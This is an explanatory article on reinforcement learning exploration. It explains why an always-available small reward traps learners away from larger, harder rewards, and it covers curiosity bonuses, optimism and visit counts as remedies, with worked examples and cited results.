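# Intrinsic motivation for discovering harder reward sources when an easy reward is always available

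## What is the problem of an easy reward that never runs out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. If a small score is always available for almost no effort, the program may learn to collect it repeatedly and never discover that a longer, more skilled course of action would have earned far more. Foraging animals face a similar choice between a food source they know and a better one they have yet to find.

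### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, usually a probability for each action in each state.

The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, so the next reward matters only as part of that sum. In a task with no end the sum could grow without limit, so researchers usually discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the return as G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … A smaller γ gives distant rewards less weight. A reward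 a hundred steps away keeps 37% of its weight at γ = 0.99, while a reward only ten steps away keeps about a thousandth at γ = 0.5.

A reinforcement learner has no ready-made data set and learns from the actions it tries. It must choose between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best given what it knows, and exploring, which means trying another action to find out whether it is better. According to Amin and colleagues, an agent that has seen only a small part of its environment will make bad decisions, but exploring unfamiliar parts means giving up reward it could have had now.

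Extrinsic reward, such as points, food or a coin, defines the task. Intrinsic reward is computed by the agent for itself, for instance for novelty, surprise or improvement. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, took the distinction from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself. They built a simulated playroom that included a light switch, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. Their agent earned intrinsic reward whenever the light or sound changed in a way its model had failed to predict. As the model improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to other events. It mastered the light switch early and later learned to make the monkey cry out, which takes fourteen actions from scratch.

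Nobody gave the playroom agent a curriculum (an ordering of tasks from easy to hard), though Chentanez and colleagues did decide in advance to reward it for changes in light and sound. A curriculum is external when someone or something other than the learner chooses the ordering. For example, an engineer who wants a robot arm to lift a cube might reward it first for reaching the cube, then for moving it, then for lifting it. Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind (2021) used a curriculum of this sort as a baseline. They gave another learner five behaviours picked at random from those that curious exploration had already produced, and these sped up learning to lift the cube about as much as the hand-designed rewards did. The researchers still chose the lifting task, but the result suggests that a teacher's ordering is not always necessary.

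### A ten-cell example

In a made-up example, an agent starts in the first of ten cells in a row and can choose between two actions in every cell, Take and Advance. Take gives a reward of 0.1 and returns the agent to the start. Advance gives no reward and moves the agent one cell along. The exception is the tenth consecutive Advance, which gives a reward of 10 and returns the agent to the start.

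An agent that always takes earns 0.1 a step, while one that always advances earns 10 every ten steps, or 1 a step. One Take anywhere along the row wipes out the agent's progress. The 0.1 is an easy reward, meaning a small one that the agent can reliably get at any time with little skill. The 10 is a hard reward, meaning a larger one at the end of a long or skilled sequence of actions that the agent has not yet learned.

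Always advancing has a higher discounted return than always taking the easy reward, unless the agent discounts future rewards heavily. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, always taking has a return of 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10, while always advancing has a return of 10γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 95.5. The two returns are equal when γ is roughly 0.68, and advancing is better above that.

That comparison assumes that the agent knows what lies at the end of the row, but it may only suspect something. *Why wait?* (2026), a theoretical treatment of decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, models exploration as an investment. The agent gives up some reward Δ now and, with some probability, finds an option that gives more reward on every later step. The expected gain is therefore like a dividend of D per step, and exploring is worthwhile when γD + γ²D + γ³D + … exceeds Δ. A completely myopic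 agent compares only the immediate rewards, while an agent with γ close to 1 always explores.

With ten cells, one full attempt means forgoing ten Takes, which lowers the discounted return by about 0.96 at γ = 0.99. Success raises the agent's return from 10 to about 95.5. By the same reasoning, an attempt is worth making if the agent puts the chance of finding the reward of 10 above about 1.1%. But a learner starting from nothing has only its record of individual actions, in which Take has always produced a reward and Advance has not yet produced one. It doesn't hold the hypothesis that ten Advances in a row might lead to a reward.

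It also matters that the easy reward never runs out. Much of classical foraging theory concerns when to leave a source that is depleting, where the forager has a growing reason to go. In the ten cells, the thousandth Take gives exactly the same reward as the first, so depletion never gives the agent a reason to leave.

Staying with the easy reward can be the best choice. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, modelled a forager on a line of sites. It starts on a reward of 1 per step that never depletes, unaware of a larger one at the far end. It moves at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise heads for the best reward it has visited. If ε is zero, it stays at the near reward forever. When the distant reward was 2.5 times the near one and ten sites away, never exploring was the best policy, because the reward lost to travel exceeded the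 gain from finding the larger source. Doubling the distant reward to 5, or halving the distance to five sites, made some exploration worthwhile.

Wolfe and Plotkin also found that, outside extreme settings, the expected payoff has two peaks, one at no exploration and one at a moderate rate. A forager that explores very little therefore does worse than one that never explores. This seems important for any learner that adjusts its curiosity in small steps, because the first step away from zero lowers its expected payoff. In the ten-cell example, a reasonably patient agent should leave the easy reward.

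### Sparse, deceptive and easy rewards

People often run together three different reasons why an agent fails to find a large reward.

Sparse reward is reward so rare that the learner gets almost no signal. If Take gave no reward in the ten-cell row, every action would look equally worthless until the agent first happened to advance ten times in a row. In one published experiment in the playroom, Chentanez and colleagues gave extrinsic reward only for making the monkey cry out. An agent with only this reward learned the task with difficulty, while an agent that also had intrinsic reward learned it much more easily, on average over 100 repetitions. This is good evidence that intrinsic reward helps when extrinsic reward is sparse, but weaker evidence about easy rewards, because no other extrinsic reward was available to compete with the agent's curiosity.

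A reward is deceptive if following its immediate increases leads an agent away from the best policy. For example, the ten-cell row could have a side passage that gives rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in turn and then ends at a wall. The rising rewards look like progress, but an agent that follows them ends up further from the reward of 10 than when it started.

The steady easy reward causes a different problem. Its signal is present and accurate, but it is good enough that the agent stops searching. The take action gives a reward of 0.1, which the agent estimates correctly after a few tries, and more data would only confirm the estimate. The agent lacks information about things it has not done, and repeating take will not provide it.

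The line between deceptive and easy reward is blurry. Many writers would call Take deceptive, since an agent that shifts towards it gains at once and moves away from the best policy. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A designer can correct a misleading signal, but the reward for Take has no error to correct. Also, a small curiosity reward that would determine what the agent does if every other action gave zero has to compete, in the ten cells, with 0.1 on every step.

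*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes probably the cleanest published version of the easy-reward problem. An agent starts in the second cell from the left of a corridor and can move left or right. The leftmost cell holds a small coin, the rightmost cell holds a large coin, and the cells between them are empty. If the discount factor γ is high enough, the best policy is to walk right. In the paper's related test environments, the small "distracting" coins gave a reward of 0.1 and the large one gave 1, which happens to be the same ratio as between always taking and always advancing.

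The corridor also shows that the trap depends on how the agent learns. Parisi and colleagues consider an agent that begins with an unrealistically high estimate of every action. Trying an action lowers its estimate to what the agent found, so untried actions keep looking better, and the agent eventually reaches the large coin. But this optimism works only while the agent can see its rewards. In a second version of the corridor, the agent must first take a penalty to push a button, or else it collects coins without observing what they were worth. Without those observations, its high estimates are never corrected, so both coins look equally good and it goes to the left one because it is nearer. In the experiments, optimism also failed in an environment with fully visible rewards where a random current kept pushing the agent to the left.

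In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) came close to directly testing how much damage a small, genuine reward can do. They kept the task fixed and changed only what was rewarded. The agent had to find an invisible path across a grid, and a step off the path sent it back to the beginning, so it needed to remember where it had gone wrong. They trained five types of neural network with memory, with ten runs each. The figures that follow are for agents without any intrinsic reward.

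| What the task paid for | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|
| Reaching the end of the path (1) | 14–20% |
| The same, plus a tiny payment for re-entering known tiles | 2–7% |
| The same as the first row, minus a small charge for each step off the path | 0% |

The tiny reward was less than a thousandth of the main reward. Collected on every step forever, it would be worth only about 0.16 after discounting, compared with 1 for finishing the path, so the best policy did not change. The agents still did worse with it, and worse than agents that had no guidance before reaching the goal. The penalty for stepping off the path fits the description of a deceptive reward because avoiding it brings an immediate gain, and the agents kept moving among tiles they had learned were safe until time ran out.

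Easy rewards can make a hard search harder, but whether they do depends on the task. In a second task, which required the agent to remember an object and turn the correct way at a junction, the extra reward had no comparable effect. With or without it, three of the five networks scored 50%, which is chance. The other two networks' scores dropped by amounts well within the spread between runs.

### Three questions, and a definition of self-development

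This problem raises three questions. Why do learners stay with an easy reward when they would get more reward by leaving? What could make them leave if no teacher puts their tasks in order? How could an observer tell that an agent had developed, and not just collected more reward?

Watching the agent is not enough to answer the last of these, as a small classroom demonstration shows. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) used a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10, eight steps from the start, and pits that normally carry a penalty. When Jueng replaced the penalty with a reward of 5, the trained agent walked into a pit in all ten runs, as if it preferred the pit to the goal. But an exact calculation showed that walking to the goal had a return of 6.38 from the start, and walking to a pit only about 4.0. The agent had found the nearer reward, which ended the episode, and had never properly explored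 beyond it. When Jueng raised the pit reward to 20, the agent again chose a pit in all ten runs, and this time the choice was correct. Jueng admits that he initially misread the first case.

He addressed this by computing the best possible policy and comparing the agent against it. That is easy with 25 cells but infeasible in most interesting environments, so an observer usually needs another way to find out what an agent can do.

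From here on, self-development means that an agent becomes able to obtain harder rewards through experience it selected itself, without an external curriculum.

Total reward is a poor guide to either part. In the ten-cell row, an agent that picks its two actions at random earns about 0.055 a step, nearly all of it from Take, and very occasionally completes the row by luck. If it is trained until it always takes, its reward rises to 0.1 a step, which looks like learning on a chart of total reward, but its chance of ever reaching the 10 falls to zero. An agent that has learned to advance nine times but then chooses Take is one action short of the hard reward, yet it earns only 0.01 a step, a tenth of what the agent that always takes earns.

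An observer also can't tell from total reward whether an agent meets the second part of the definition. A teacher could start an agent in the tenth cell, then in the ninth, and so on back to the first, until it advanced every time. That agent would earn 1 a step, the same as one that had worked out the row for itself. To tell the two apart, the observer needs a record of how the agent got its experience. To measure ability separately from reward earned, the observer can switch off the easy reward after training and see what the agent can still obtain.

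## Why does an easy reward trap a learner?

In the ten-cell row, a learner with no initial preference tends to end up always taking, even though always advancing would earn ten times as much. One reason is that the agent learns only about what it does. Another is that some learning rules would go wrong even with perfect information.

### The agent chooses its own data

A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, so a change in its policy also changes what it will learn from next. In the ten-cell row, a shift towards Take makes ten consecutive Advances much rarer.

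Let p be the probability that the agent advances on any given step, and let Eₙ be the average number of steps until it first advances n times in a row. To get a run of n, the agent must first get a run of n − 1 and then take one more step. That step completes the run with probability p. Otherwise the agent starts again from nothing. So Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₙ, which rearranges to Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/p. Since E₀ = 0, this gives

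Eₙ = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ = (1/pⁿ − 1)/(1 − p).

A uniformly random agent has p = 0.5. It needs 2 steps on average for one Advance, 6 for two in a row, 14 for three, and 2,046 for ten. If the agent has come to prefer Take and acts at random only 10% of the time, half of its random actions are Advances, so p = 0.05. The average wait for ten Advances in a row is then (20¹⁰ − 1)/0.95, or about 10¹³ steps, which would take about four months at a million steps a second.

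| How the agent behaves | Chance of Advance on each step | Average steps to the first hard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always at random | 50% | 2,046 |
| Takes, but acts at random half the time | 25% | 1.4 million |
| Takes, but acts at random 10% of the time | 5% | 10.8 trillion |
| Advances, but acts at random 10% of the time | 95% | 13 |

The agents in the last two rows experiment equally often. They differ only in what they do the rest of the time, and that makes one wait about 800 billion times as long as the other.

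The preference for Take can form very early. Yasui (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describes one of the simplest learning rules, Sarsa. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s, and after every step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets how far the estimate moves. If every estimate starts at zero, the first Take is enough to make Take look better than an Advance that has produced nothing. A uniformly random agent has only about a 4% chance of completing the row within its first 100 steps, and by then a learner that usually picks the action with the highest estimate will have settled on Take.

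Reaching the reward of 10 once by luck does not immediately change the agent's behavior. Sarsa changes only the estimate for the action just taken, so the first reward of 10 raises only the estimate for Advance in the tenth cell. The estimate for Advance in the ninth cell can rise only when the agent next advances from there, and each earlier estimate can rise only after the one for the next cell has risen. An agent that advances 5% of the time would need about 540 billion more steps to reach the tenth cell again. Rules that pass a reward back over several steps at once shorten this process, but the agent must still reach the reward once before they can help.

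The long wait comes mostly from scattering the random actions. Suppose an agent repeatedly takes the easy reward 90 times and then acts at random for ten steps. It still acts at random 10% of the time, but each ten-step burst has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the row. The average wait falls from 10¹³ steps to about 102,000.

RiverSwim, from 2008, is the standard test problem of this kind. An agent moves along a chain of states that represents a river. It can repeatedly collect a small reward at the downstream end, or a large one at the upstream end. A current pushes the agent downstream, so swimming upstream sometimes fails. Yasui notes that some agents never explore the upstream end, because the small reward keeps them downstream and the swim is hard.

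RiverSwim is more forgiving than the ten-cell row because a failed stroke sets the agent back only part of the way. In a made-up version with six positions, each upstream stroke gains one position with probability 60% and otherwise loses one, while drifting always loses one. Starting from the downstream end, an agent that always swims upstream takes about 16 steps on average to reach the top, a uniformly random agent takes about 286, and an agent that drifts except for 10% random actions takes about 39 million. These gaps would widen quickly in a longer river.

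Yasui also built a test problem called AlpineSki that is closer to the ten cells. The agent starts at one side of a mountaintop and can ski down at any time for a small reward, which ends the attempt. Skiing down from the far side, about 20 steps away, gives a large reward. A uniformly random agent would need around two million steps on average to traverse 20 times in a row.

### Policy gradients favour what is already likely

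Some learners would move towards the easy reward even if they knew the exact value of every action. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, and it raises the probability of actions in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the current average. The policy usually gives each possible output y a score θ_y, called a logit. An output can be a single action or, for a language model, a whole answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

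π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_z), with the sum over all outputs z.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which outputs gain probability under this kind of training. In the simplest case, where training on one output has no direct effect on the logits of the others, each logit changes at the rate

dθ_y/dt = π(y) × (r(y) − V).

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, V is the average reward under the current policy, and r(y) − V is the output's advantage. The factor π(y) is the problem, because an output that the policy rarely produces gets a proportionally small push, however good it is.

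Suppose the best output gives a reward of 1, a mediocre one gives 0.8, and all the others give −1. The policy starts with probability 0.001 on the best output and 0.1 on the mediocre one, so the average reward is 0.001 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.899 × 1 = −0.818. The best output has a larger advantage than the mediocre one (1.818 against 1.618), but its logit grows at a rate of only 0.001 × 1.818 = 0.0018. The mediocre output's logit grows at 0.1 × 1.618 = 0.162, about 89 times faster.

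The best output can even lose probability while its logit rises, because a softmax probability depends on how one logit compares with the rest. If 899 equally unlikely bad outputs share the remaining probability, then initially the best output's probability shrinks at about 1.4% per unit of time and the mediocre output's grows at about 15%.

Shang and colleagues proved that this can delay learning by any length of time. They compared training on the true reward with training on an altered reward that gives the mediocre output the lowest score. For any length of time T, if the best output starts out unlikely enough, training on the true reward takes at least T longer than training on the altered one to come close to the best possible true reward.

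In their proof, the mediocre output's logit grows faster at first, and the best output loses probability until the policy is almost certain to choose the mediocre one. Learning then nearly stops. The average reward almost equals the mediocre reward, so the mediocre output has almost no advantage, while the best output's advantage is multiplied by a tiny probability. If the best output starts with probability q, escaping takes time at least of order q^(−14/13). Under the altered reward, the policy moves straight to the best output in time at most of order 1/q.

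The theorem assumes a softmax policy, a single input, and exact gradients. Exact gradients make the result more striking, because the learner knows the average effect of every output, including the better one, without having to sample any. However, the conditions on the starting policy are narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the full statement requires the bad outputs to have a total probability between 4% and 8% and the best output to have a probability below about one in a million, so the mediocre output starts above 90%. The worked case above doesn't meet these conditions, but its initial growth rates follow from the logit equation alone.

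The guaranteed ratio between the two training times grows slowly as the best output becomes rarer. Because the two exponents are close, making that output a million times rarer only about triples the ratio. These are bounds, and actual training may do better or worse than they require.

Shang and colleagues also ran simulations with the same three rewards. When they trained on the true reward, the policy first concentrated on the output worth 0.8 and stalled there. When they changed that output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. The delay grew as they made the best output rarer at the start, and trends were similar when the learner estimated its gradients from samples. They found a related pattern when they gave a language model partial credit for its answers.

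Similarity between outputs can reverse the effect. In a more general version of the model, each output has a list of numbers called a feature vector, and training on one output also moves the logits of outputs with similar vectors. The overlap between two outputs is the inner product of their feature vectors. In the worked case, with vectors of length 1, an overlap of 0.1 between the mediocre and best outputs makes the best output's logit grow about ten times faster than before, with most of the growth coming from the mediocre reward. An overlap of −0.1 makes that logit fall. Shang and colleagues proved that a negative overlap lengthens the delay and can keep the policy from ever reaching the best output, while learning may need the mediocre reward to succeed when the two outputs are extremely similar.

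An easy reward might teach the learner something useful for reaching the hard one, as a coin for completing the first half of a difficult jump might. In the ten cells, however, Take and Advance compete, so any increase in the probability of Take lowers the probability of Advance.

### How slow is the escape?

Researchers knew about part of this problem before 2026. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), Mei, Xiao and colleagues called it the "softmax gravity well" and proved that learning with a softmax policy must be sensitive to where it starts. They also showed that a policy already concentrated on a suboptimal output takes a long time to leave it. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) pointed out that the best action's probability may fall during learning. Shang and colleagues later described how a policy becomes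 concentrated on a suboptimal output.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, for a single choice with exact gradients and a suitable step size, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward after t updates is at most 5/(t × c²), where c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. This guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 after a million updates if c is 0.01, but only after 100 million if c is 0.001. The policy does reach the best action eventually, but an attractive mediocre action can make c very small, and the number of updates needed to guarantee a given gap grows as 1/c².

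*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains why bad actions make a mediocre one attractive. In its example, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The common bad action lowers the average reward to 0.149, so the action worth 0.9 has a large advantage, and its logit initially grows 4.4 times faster than the best action's. The policy moved towards that action and needed over 7,000 updates to escape. When the policy almost always chooses the action worth 0.9, the best action gains on it only if the best action is at least four times as likely as the bad one.

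The same thing can happen in the ten-cell row. An agent that tries Advance and fails earns nothing on those steps. This lowers its average reward below 0.1, so Take then looks better than average. Failed exploration can therefore strengthen the agent's habit of choosing Take, which it would need to break to reach the harder reward.

Mei and Osband's remedy is to weight each action's contribution to the update according to its advantage times its surprisal, −log π(y), which is larger for rarer actions. This preserves nearly all the influence of rare good actions and removes most of the influence of rare bad ones. They proved that in the limiting version, which discards every action with a negative advantage, the time needed to leave the neighbourhood of a suboptimal action grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely that action is than the best one. This holds if the best action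 starts with at least a modest share of the remaining probability. They also give a counterexample in which the method gets stuck when different situations share parameters. In a test with a neural network and images of handwritten digits, however, it recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary method.

That remedy depends on the learner having an accurate advantage for the better action. In the ten cells, the first Advance may have a negative advantage even with perfect information, because its value depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the agent keeps acting at random, an exact calculation of average reward shows that Take is better in the first three cells and Advance is better in the other seven. The random agent spends about 88% of its steps in the first three cells. A policy gradient will therefore begin by strengthening Take there, which makes the agent visit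 the other seven cells less often.

The problem is worse for an agent that can't tell the cells apart, so that it has a single probability p of advancing everywhere. Its average reward per step is

0.1(1 − p) + 10p¹⁰(1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰).

This equals 0.1 when p is 0. It falls to about 0.055 when p is about 0.51 and then climbs towards 1. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 and moves in small steps towards higher reward will therefore end up always taking. This is a local optimum, where every small change lowers the agent's reward, so more time will not help.

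*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example with two cooperating learners. Each learner chooses a or b, and the pair receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If each learner chooses a less than a third of the time, each can raise the joint reward by choosing b more often, so they settle on the payoff of 1. A single learner that chooses among the four combinations has no such local optimum. The ten cells resemble the two-learner case because the hard reward needs several choices to change together, and changing one alone only loses a Take.

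### Learning one thing at a time

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a different problem, which can affect agents that have several tasks to learn. The agent learns the tasks one after another, with long plateaus in between, even when learning them together would be faster. This happens only under two conditions. The first is negative interference, where improving on one task makes the agent worse at another because the tasks share parts of the network. The second is that the agent learns little about tasks it performs badly, since it rarely produces successful attempts to learn from.

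Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first situation, action 2 earns 1 in the second, and everything else earns nothing. Besides its separate parameters for each situation, the agent has one shared parameter that raises the probability of one action in both situations and lowers the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be its probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. Under exact policy gradients, J₁ changes at the rate

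2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and J₂ follows the same formula with the two swapped. The first term is what the agent learns from the situation itself, and the second is the damage done through the shared parameter.

If the agent is right half the time on the first task and 10% of the time on the second, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 and J₂ falls at a rate of 0.006. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region, because the agent improves on only one task. Once the agent masters the first task, the interference from it fades and performance on the second can start to recover, but by then the agent almost never gets the second task right. At J₁ = 0.99 and J₂ = 0.01, total performance improves more than 600 times more slowly than when both are 0.5.

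The slow stretch lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but an upward route still exists, as at a mountain pass. This example has saddle points where performance is perfect on one task and zero on the other. The agent stops permanently only if it lands exactly on one of these points, but it can learn very slowly when it passes nearby.

Schaul and colleagues tested both conditions by removing them. When each task had its own network, the interference and the long plateaus vanished. The same happened when the agent gathered data by choosing actions uniformly at random, or when a supervisor supplied the correct action. Under supervision, the learning signal for a task is proportional to 1 − J, so it is strongest when the agent performs worst. Under policy gradients, it is proportional to J(1 − J), because the agent has to succeed before it can learn from success. When both conditions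 were present and the agent started from poor performance, about 20% of simulated runs passed through an extremely flat plateau. With eight tasks, most runs learned the later tasks one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

Ray interference can occur even when tasks are equally easy and have equal rewards. In the example, the rewards are equal, and a small lead at the start determines which task the agent learns first. An easy reward that is always available provides such a lead. It also makes the second condition more severe. The agent in the example keeps encountering both situations however badly it does, whereas in the ten cells, the agent's own actions determine whether it sees the later cells at all. Schaul and colleagues expected this in full reinforcement learning, where an agent tends to favour places where it already gets reward.

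It is less clear how often ray interference occurs in practice. Schaul and colleagues suspected that it causes some plateaus in Atari games, where skills such as eating pellets and avoiding ghosts might interfere, but they did not test this. They also acknowledged that many complex tasks show no plateaus. They warned that choosing tasks by recent learning progress, as some agents do when setting their own tasks, can make the problem worse because it gives more practice to whichever task is already improving.

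### What long training does to later learning

An agent that has spent a long time on an easy reward may also become worse at learning new things. Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn after long training "loss of plasticity". A related problem is primacy bias, in which an agent gives too much weight to its earliest experience and adapts poorly to what comes later.

One possible cause is saturation, in which units in a neural network get stuck near an extreme output and barely respond to further training. According to Schaul and colleagues, networks that learn tasks strictly one after another can exhaust their capacity this way and never reach their full potential. They were summarising a known difficulty and did not measure it. They also found it puzzling that networks trained on many tasks at once do so much better, if those networks also end up learning the tasks in sequence.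 This is some reason to suspect that long training on an easy reward does lasting harm, but the evidence is much weaker than the theorems and simulations that support the softmax trap.

A softmax policy can be slow to change even when nothing is wrong with the network. If the rewards of two options differ by Δ and the policy chooses the better one with probability p, the logit equation implies that p grows at the rate 2Δp²(1 − p)². When Δ = 0.1, p takes about 540 units of time to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 5,100 to rise from 0.1% to 50%.

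Long training on the other option makes p small. Suppose an agent starts with no preference, trains for a million units of time, and then the rewards of the two options swap. It will need another million units to lose the preference it learned. If the gap between the rewards is ten times as large after the swap, this takes a tenth as long. Slow adaptation is therefore not enough to show that an agent's network has lost the ability to learn. A fairer test would be to train the old network and a fresh one on the same recorded examples of the hard reward. If only the fresh network learned from them, the long training would be a plausible cause of the old network's failure to learn.

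### Failing to find the reward, or declining it

All of these mechanisms can stop an agent from reaching a reward it would be better off pursuing. But an agent that knows all about the hard reward may still be right to leave it alone, depending on how heavily it discounts the future.

In the ten-cell row, the discount factor γ at which taking and advancing are equally good, about 0.68, comes from setting the value of ten Takes equal to that of a reward of 10 on the tenth step:

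0.1(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹) = 10γ⁹.

Below that threshold, an agent that starts in the first cell and knows the whole row should take every time. At γ = 0.5, for instance, always taking is worth 0.2, while always advancing is worth only about 0.02.

The threshold depends on the length of the task as well as the size of the reward. If the row had 50 cells and a final reward of 50, always advancing would still earn an average of 1 per step, but the threshold would rise to about 0.93. If a designer lengthens a task without changing the discount factor, the final reward can stop being worth seeking, and the designer can mistake the learner's preference for the easy reward for a failure of exploration.

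Limited skill produces the same threshold as discounting. Suppose an agent doesn't discount future rewards and tries to advance every time, but takes the easy reward by mistake with probability 1 − p. Its average reward is given by the earlier formula for an agent that can't tell the cells apart. For this to exceed the 0.1 from always taking the easy reward, p must be above about 0.68. The thresholds match because a discount factor enters the equation in the same way as the probability that an attempt continues at each step. An agent that advances correctly 60% of the time is therefore right to prefer the easy reward for now, even though practice could make the hard one worthwhile.

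Placing the agent further along the row can show whether it is unaware of the hard reward or has good reason to refuse it. An informed agent with γ = 0.5 should take the easy reward in the first four cells but switch to Advance from the fifth onwards, where the hard reward is close enough to be worth pursuing. An agent that has never seen the later cells has no reason to change its behaviour there. If it still takes the easy reward in the tenth cell, where one Advance would earn 10, impatience cannot explain its choice.

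## Can curiosity outbid a steady easy reward?

The usual remedy is to pay the agent for exploring. At each step the agent learns from the sum

r = r_ext + β × r_int,

where r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and the weight β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, describe this as the most common way to build intrinsic motivation into a reinforcement learner. An intrinsic reward used like this is called an exploration bonus.

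A curiosity bonus has to exceed the easy reward that the agent gives up by exploring. In the ten-cell row, the agent gives up a Take worth 0.1 each time it chooses Advance. That amount stays fixed, while most bonuses shrink as the agent gets used to its surroundings.

### How large does the bonus have to be?

Suppose the bonus for an action in a particular cell is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action there, including the current try. The first try earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1, which equals the easy reward. After that, the bonus for Advance is smaller than the easy reward the agent gives up by choosing it.

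A hundred tries can be too few for an agent to reach the end of a row of ten cells, because an unfamiliar Take also earns a bonus and every Take sends the agent back to the start. One example is an agent that looks one step ahead and picks the action with the higher sum of reward and bonus. With a weight of 1, it advances from the first cell 99 times over its lifetime, from the second 21 times, from the third 7 times, from the fourth 3 times and from the fifth once. On its only visit to the sixth cell it chooses Take, so it never reaches the seventh.

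| Weight β | What the one-step agent does before it has found the reward of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | Never leaves the first cell |
| 1 | Reaches the sixth cell once and gets no further |
| 5 | Reaches the tenth cell once and chooses Take there |
| 10 | Collects the reward of 10 after about 4,200 steps |

An agent that plans ahead does better, because it can count a bonus it will earn several steps later. Suppose the bonuses along the row have worn off and only the tenth Advance is untried. At γ = 0.99, trying it is worth giving up ten Takes if its bonus is above about 1.05. In a row of 50 cells, the bonus must be above about 6.5. The right weight on the bonus therefore depends on how long the hard task is, which the designer may not know.

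A very large weight causes the opposite problem. At β = 100, the bonus for an action stays above the hard reward until the agent has tried that action 100 times, so the agent will keep abandoning the row to try Takes in the later cells. The speed of decay also matters. A bonus of 1/N would fall to 0.1 after ten tries. Parisi and colleagues write in their survey of earlier methods that exploration can stop too early if the bonus decays quickly, and can go on too long if the bonus outweighs the task reward.

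Researchers find the weight by trial and error, and it doesn't carry over well between tasks. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tuned several bonuses by hand on small grid puzzles. For one type of curiosity, they chose a weight of 0.1 for one map and 0.000001 for another. *Count Counts* (2025) applies a count-based bonus to language models, and caps the bonus as well as scaling it so it can't overwhelm the reward for a correct answer.

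### Optimism and visit counts

The best-understood bonuses follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which treats whatever the agent has not tried much as if it were good. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c√(ln t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average reward from action a so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried it, t is the total number of steps and c sets the strength of the bonus. Because ln t keeps growing, the bonus for a neglected action slowly rises. With c = √2, an action that the agent has tried 100 times still has a bonus of 0.53 after a million steps. For a single repeated choice with bounded rewards, the total reward lost to wrong choices grows only with the logarithm of t.

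The ten-cell row needs ten choices in sequence, so an agent in the first cell must account for uncertainty in the tenth. Algorithms such as R-MAX and UCRL do this by building a model of the environment and planning as if its unknown parts were as good as they could plausibly be. If an agent in the row assumes that every untried action leads to the largest possible reward, and remembers what each one did, it can try both actions in all ten cells in 65 steps. Taking the easy reward once in each cell uses 55 steps, and completing the row uses ten more. The easy reward barely slows this agent down, because the agent expects more than 0.1 from any untried action. A uniformly random agent would need 2,046 steps on average to complete the row once.

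As Parisi and colleagues recount, researchers have proved performance bounds for optimistic learners, both in tasks that restart and in tasks that never end. A related method, posterior sampling, draws one model at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. It can be orders of magnitude more efficient than UCRL, an optimistic algorithm, though this depends heavily on its initial beliefs. The standard guarantees assume few enough states for the agent to count its visits to each one. With camera images, almost every observation is new, so a plain count would stay at one.

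One way around this is a pseudo-count. A model estimates how likely an observation is, learns from it, and estimates again. If the estimate hardly changes, the model must have already learned from many similar observations, and the agent treats the count as high.

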